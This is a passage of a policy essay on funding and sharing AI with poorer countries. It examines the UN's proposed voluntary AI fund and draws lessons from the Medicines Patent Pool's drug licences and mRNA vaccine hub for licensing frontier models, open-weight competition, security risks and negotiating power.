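| $1 billion | $2 trillion | $10 trillion |
| $3 billion | $6 trillion | $30 trillion |

Companies could spread these totals over several years. Raising $1 billion over four years would require $500 billion of transactions a year at the higher rate, or $2.5 trillion at the lower. Money from other donors would further reduce the transactions needed. The proposal doesn't specify which transactions count. An online marketplace or payments company handles far more money than it keeps as revenue, so counting the full value of the sales it processes would make the target much easier to reach.

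At the Indian summit in February 2026, Secretary-General Guterres set a target of $3 billion and called it less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true only for a company with annual revenue above $300 billion. If a company with $300 billion in revenue donated 0.05% of it, it would give $150 million a year, so raising $3 billion would take 20 such companies one year, or five companies four years. At 0.01%, it would take five times as many companies. The largest technology companies have enough revenue to fund the target, but the suggested rates would raise $3 billion only if many of them joined.

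Guterres cited "the successful airline ticket charge implemented by Unitaid" as a precedent for this contribution. The United Nations credited the charge with raising more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. The $3 billion target is more than Unitaid's share of the charge produced in almost two decades. He also cited universal service funds, which help pay for phone and internet connections in places that companies would otherwise neglect.

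A more important difference from Unitaid is that the AI contribution would be voluntary. Guterres described it as "donation-based rather than taxation-based", whereas the ticket charge is a tax that airlines cannot opt out of. A company could refuse to join the AI scheme or leave after a bad year, and one that paid would bear a cost that its rivals avoided.

Donations need no parliamentary vote, and companies could pay them directly to the fund, whereas a levy's proceeds pass through a national treasury that can keep them, as France's now does. But for a fund that needs steady income for several years, a tax is probably more reliable than the goodwill of a few large companies.

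A closer equivalent to the ticket levy would be a token tax, a charge on the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. The UN plan does not include one. Many developers already count tokens to bill their customers, just as airlines count passengers, so the tax might be fairly easy to collect. Governments would have to impose it and then agree to send at least some of the money abroad.

Guterres drew more practical detail from other health bodies. The idea of releasing grants as countries reach agreed milestones came from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the idea of raising money through bonds came from Gavi. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, which makes the money available immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. An AI fund could use such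 bonds to cover the high upfront cost of data centres, although computing equipment may be obsolete long before donors finish paying.

Progress since the proposal has been slow. After submitting it, Guterres told governments that consultations on setting up the fund would begin soon, according to the United Nations. In July 2026 he said in Shanghai that recommendations for the fund would follow soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a related network to exchange expertise on AI.

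Guterres's fund was still a proposal at the summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. It has apparently attracted no public pledges so far. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will probably have to find the donors.

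## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A licence for an HIV pill mostly removes a legal obstacle, because a good generic maker can work out how to make the medicine. Patents are probably a minor obstacle to sharing frontier AI compared with secret weights, expensive computing power and the fear of misuse.

### An imagined licence

Suppose a frontier developer licensed its best model to a hosting company in Kenya, which would run it in a local data centre and sell access across East Africa. The judgements about this licence's clauses are inferences from how the pool's medicine licences work.

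A drug patent describes the invention publicly, so a medicine licence can consist mainly of permission to use it. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights secret, so a licence for the Kenyan company would have to include the weights, the software that runs them and some engineering help.

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes two older inventions, one shared and one kept secret. A proprietary AI model is more like the secret one. Volvo let other carmakers use its 1959 patent on the three-point seat belt for free, and the design spread quickly. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, hid their obstetric forceps for more than three generations. Other doctors adopted forceps only after a Flemish surgeon independently invented a similar tool and published the details.

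Pooling would do little to lower the price of a frontier model, because one company normally owns all of it and there are no separate royalties to combine. A pool could still save effort by offering many hosts one standard contract. Pooling might help more with a product that has several owners, such as a clinic assistant that combines one company's language model with another's Swahili speech recognition.

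Territorial limits would be harder to enforce for AI than for medicines. Customs officers can inspect boxes of pills, and a diverted shipment costs the originator only the sales in that shipment. With AI, the Kenyan host's customers could connect from Germany. Checks on payment cards and business registrations would probably stop large foreign companies from openly buying at Kenyan prices, but they would not help if someone stole the weights, because one leaked copy could serve any market indefinitely. The developer might therefore insist on keeping the weights encrypted on machines it controlled, which would amount to hosted access from a building in Kenya.

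Medicine licences also rely on outside quality checks, and general-purpose AI has no close equivalent. The Kenyan host could start with an exact copy of the model, but it might then compress the model to save money, retrain it on local data or change its safety filters, any of which could alter its answers.

For health tools, a project that three non-profit organisations launched in July 2026 may partly substitute for approval before sale. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026) describes working groups that are developing ways to test whether a tool works in a particular setting, and guidance for governments that want to buy one. The tests and guidance would help buyers choose, but developers could still sell a tool without anyone's approval. A licence could partly fill this gap by requiring the host to repeat an agreed set of tests after every change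 and publish the results.

The last problem is that a frontier model can lose its lead within months. Dolutegravir was still the main HIV treatment ten years after its approval, so generic versions were worth a three-year wait. But by the time the Kenyan company had negotiated a licence, installed chips and hired staff, the version it had licensed might be worth little. The company would need the right to each new version soon after release, so it would depend on the developer's continued cooperation.

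### The mRNA vaccine programme

The pool has already worked on mRNA vaccines, for which know-how was a main obstacle. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for the body to make a harmless piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. The companies that made them during the COVID-19 pandemic largely neglected poorer countries. In June 2021 the World Health Organization and the pool launched a programme to spread the technology from a hub at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town.

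Afrigen and its South African partners had set their budget assuming that an established manufacturer would teach them. For *'Our project, your problem?'*, Herder and Benavides (2024) interviewed 35 people involved in the programme or working in related fields. Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and CureVac were all unwilling to share their technology. "They didn't even want to talk," said Petro Terblanche, Afrigen's chief executive.

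Afrigen worked from public information, copying the published composition of Moderna's vaccine but designing its own manufacturing process. University scientists in Johannesburg designed the DNA template, and Afrigen bought a standard machine for wrapping the mRNA in tiny particles of fat. It had a candidate vaccine within six months. American government scientists later trained some of its staff.

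The rest took much longer. Afrigen did not complete its first transfer of the technology, to the South African vaccine maker Biovac, until September 2024, according to WHO's *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*. It obtained accreditation for good manufacturing practice, the quality standard for producing medicines, in May 2026. By October the programme had completed four demonstrations of the process for its 15 manufacturers, the Medicines Patent Pool reported, though these did not mean the factories were ready for production. The programme had also stopped clinical development of the COVID-19 vaccine candidate, which will therefore probably never reach patients.

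By 2024 donors had committed $117 million to the programme, but demand for COVID-19 vaccines had fallen. Its organisers now hope to make vaccines for diseases such as tuberculosis, and they need another €25 million for coordination alone between 2027 and 2030. The programme also needs customers. Medical Brief's *Governments’ support urged for purchase of regional mRNA jabs* reported that the pool's director, Charles Gore, had urged governments to buy what their regional manufacturers produce. South Africa had recently chosen a supplier of cheaper pneumococcal vaccines over Biovac.

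Because the programme paid for the technology, the pool could set better terms than it usually gets from originators. Nearly all the manufacturers that signed received royalty-free rights to sell in any low- or middle-income country, and they must share their improvements. The price terms are weaker, because a manufacturer must cap its price at production cost plus 20% only if the product targets a declared international health emergency. Herder and Benavides also criticised the two Geneva organisations for keeping tight control over a programme meant to make other countries more independent.

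Afrigen's experience suggests that a capable team can reproduce the basics of a secret technology without the originator's help, but may take years to turn them into a product. A Kenyan company that tried to train its own frontier model would probably have the same problem, and the leading models would keep improving in the meantime. If it received finished weights, it could skip most of that work, so in this respect AI would be easier to transfer than a vaccine.

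### Computing power, electricity and skills

Unlike a pill, which costs its maker almost nothing after it is sold, a model uses computing power and electricity every time it answers a question. The Kenyan company would therefore still have large bills even if its licence were free.

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but hosting it takes a lot of hardware. The weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home by 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A host using chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would need at least 18 of them just to hold the compressed version, and more to serve many customers at once.

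Most users would rent access instead. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that having a leading model read a million tokens and write a million more cost about $18. That was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Moonshot charges $12 for the same amount, based on the prices in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At the same income levels, that would be about 6% in India and 11% in Ethiopia. The price of a token has fallen, but people who give models longer tasks may use many more tokens.

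Hosting the model in Kenya might keep data in the country, but customers would still need devices, reliable electricity, an internet connection and the skills to use the model well. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an open licence from real access for this reason. An international alliance certifies software and data as "digital public goods", but it had not yet recognised any AI system under its standard.

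The Medicines Patent Pool now warns of a similar problem in the mRNA programme, where new vaccine factories may be underused without trained staff, capable regulators, reliable supplies, finance and buyers. Data centres probably face much the same risk. Donors bought HIV drugs for people who could not afford even generics, and an AI licence would probably need similar support to reach people who cannot pay.

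### Open-weight models as generics

Open-weight models resemble generics in that many companies can host the same model and compete on price. However, they are separate products rather than copies of proprietary models. They reach similar scores later, and their developers choose to release them. For example, Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro under its own licence.

Open-weight models match the scores of proprietary models after a short delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the delay on 3 December 2026 at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

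The lag may be longer on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide. The best open-weight model in a comparison based on more than 17,500 real tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked only 13th overall.

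Even ten months is much shorter than the three years between the dolutegravir licence and the first generic shipments. But the savings are smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, a proprietary Anthropic model that scores slightly higher, whereas generic competition cut the prices of older HIV drugs by more than 99%. Competing hosts may lower Kimi's price further, but they still have to pay for chips and electricity.

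Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain part of the short lag, but this is disputed. OpenAI has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. The practice is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing products. If distillation explains much of the short lag, stricter controls could lengthen the lag, and countries that rely on open-weight models would lose some of the benefit.

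The short lag also supports the first of five challenges to AI benefit sharing that Dennis and colleagues identified, which is that it may be redundant because the market will spread AI anyway. (The others are that it may be intractable, increase risks, conflict with geopolitical goals or become a tool of coercion.) HIV drug companies hardly sold their medicines in Africa at first, whereas a Kenyan business can already rent or download a good model. A licence would mainly offer earlier access to the best models. The redundancy objection is much weaker against paying for electricity, internet connections and training, which the market has been slower to provide.

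### The security objection

Sharing the most capable models may also help attackers. Unlike a drug company with a bad batch of pills, an AI developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

Recent evidence supports this concern. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 used published security fixes for Firefox to write working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best proprietary ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

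These findings also limit the objection, because licensing a proprietary model to a careful host probably adds little risk if an open-weight model of similar ability is already public. The added risk comes mainly in the months when the licensed model can do things that no public model can. During that time, the model might also be easier to steal from a small hosting company than from the developer.

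Hosted access is the most direct way to share frontier AI while guarding against misuse, because the developer keeps the weights, monitors use and can cut off a customer. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a proposal for what the US government might offer other countries, also suggests sharing narrow models built for a purpose such as healthcare, or models one to three generations behind the developer's best. Narrow models are easier to evaluate, but they lack much of what makes frontier AI useful. Older models may offer recipients little that open-weight models do not.

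Developers can also try to remove dangerous abilities before releasing a model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of doing this unusually frank for a launch announcement. The company measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. But someone with the weights and suitable data might be able to train that ability back in.

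### Why a developer or government would agree

The pool can only ask companies for licences, and originators licensed HIV drugs partly because they faced the threat of compulsory licences. Chan Park, the pool's chief lawyer, told Herder and Benavides that "we just have to live with it" when a company keeps refusing.

A compulsory licence would be a weak threat against an AI developer. Kenya could override a patent within its borders, but it could not order a company with no weights in the country to hand them over. The developer also needs a local partner less than a drug company does. Drug companies could leave manufacturing and sales in small markets to generic makers, whereas an AI company can sell to Kenyans online from data centres it already runs, and can cut its price if it wants more customers there.

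Some countries have other ways to put pressure on AI companies. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggested that India could demand better terms because it was already OpenAI's second-largest market. A government could make public contracts conditional on local hosting or lower prices. Smaller countries would probably have to bargain together. Open-weight models also help these countries, because they can credibly threaten to use one instead.

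Buyers could also reward companies for sharing. Guaranteed purchases helped lower the price of dolutegravir, and a group of health ministries could similarly commit to buying a set amount of AI services. This would be easier than persuading companies to act against their interests, the problem at the core of Dennis and colleagues' worry that benefit sharing may be intractable. The purchases would still need donor funding, and rich countries have often broken their aid promises.

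Geopolitics may matter more than any commercial offer. By early 2025 the United States was already restricting exports of advanced AI chips, and a government that considers a model important to national security may forbid its developer to share the weights. Rivalry between the United States and China can also encourage sharing, because both want other countries to use their technology. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes offering access in return for commitments on safety. Recipients would have to believe the offer would last, which the paper identifies as a major difficulty.

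Their doubts would be reasonable. Dennis and colleagues warned that a powerful country could let others build public services around its models and then threaten to withdraw them. The HIV licences created less of this danger, because a generic maker that had learned to produce a drug kept that knowledge.

Safety therefore conflicts with independence. The developer of a hosted model can stop misuse by cutting off access, but its government can use the same power as a threat. Handing over the weights would remove most of that threat, but also most of the protection against misuse. A contract could limit the grounds for withdrawal, require several months' notice and send disputes to an independent arbitrator, but it probably could not stop a government from overriding these terms for national security reasons.

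### What carries over

Some of the pool's methods would work without a patent licence or a transfer of weights. The simplest is to charge according to national income, as ViiV did with its dolutegravir royalties. An AI company could price hosted access the same way. To limit losses from buyers who disguise their location, it could reserve the lowest prices for verified schools, clinics and public agencies.

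Publishing AI contracts would also help. A health ministry negotiating with an AI company could then see what its neighbours pay, where their data goes and how much notice they get before the service ends. Companies might resist, as ViiV did when it insisted on a secret royalty for four countries.

The most useful part of the model may be a neutral negotiator. A body that sold no AI could bargain with several developers on behalf of dozens of small countries, giving each developer one contract instead of many. Its contracts could also guarantee hospitals continued service during an epidemic or a cyberattack. The pool's May 2026 licence with Roche for an influenza drug, which covers 129 countries, similarly includes cooperation on supply problems during a health emergency (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026).

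This would be closer to collective purchasing than to a patent pool. It would require people who understand computing contracts and model testing. The Medicines Patent Pool has a small staff and a background in drug patents, so it is not an obvious choice for the job.
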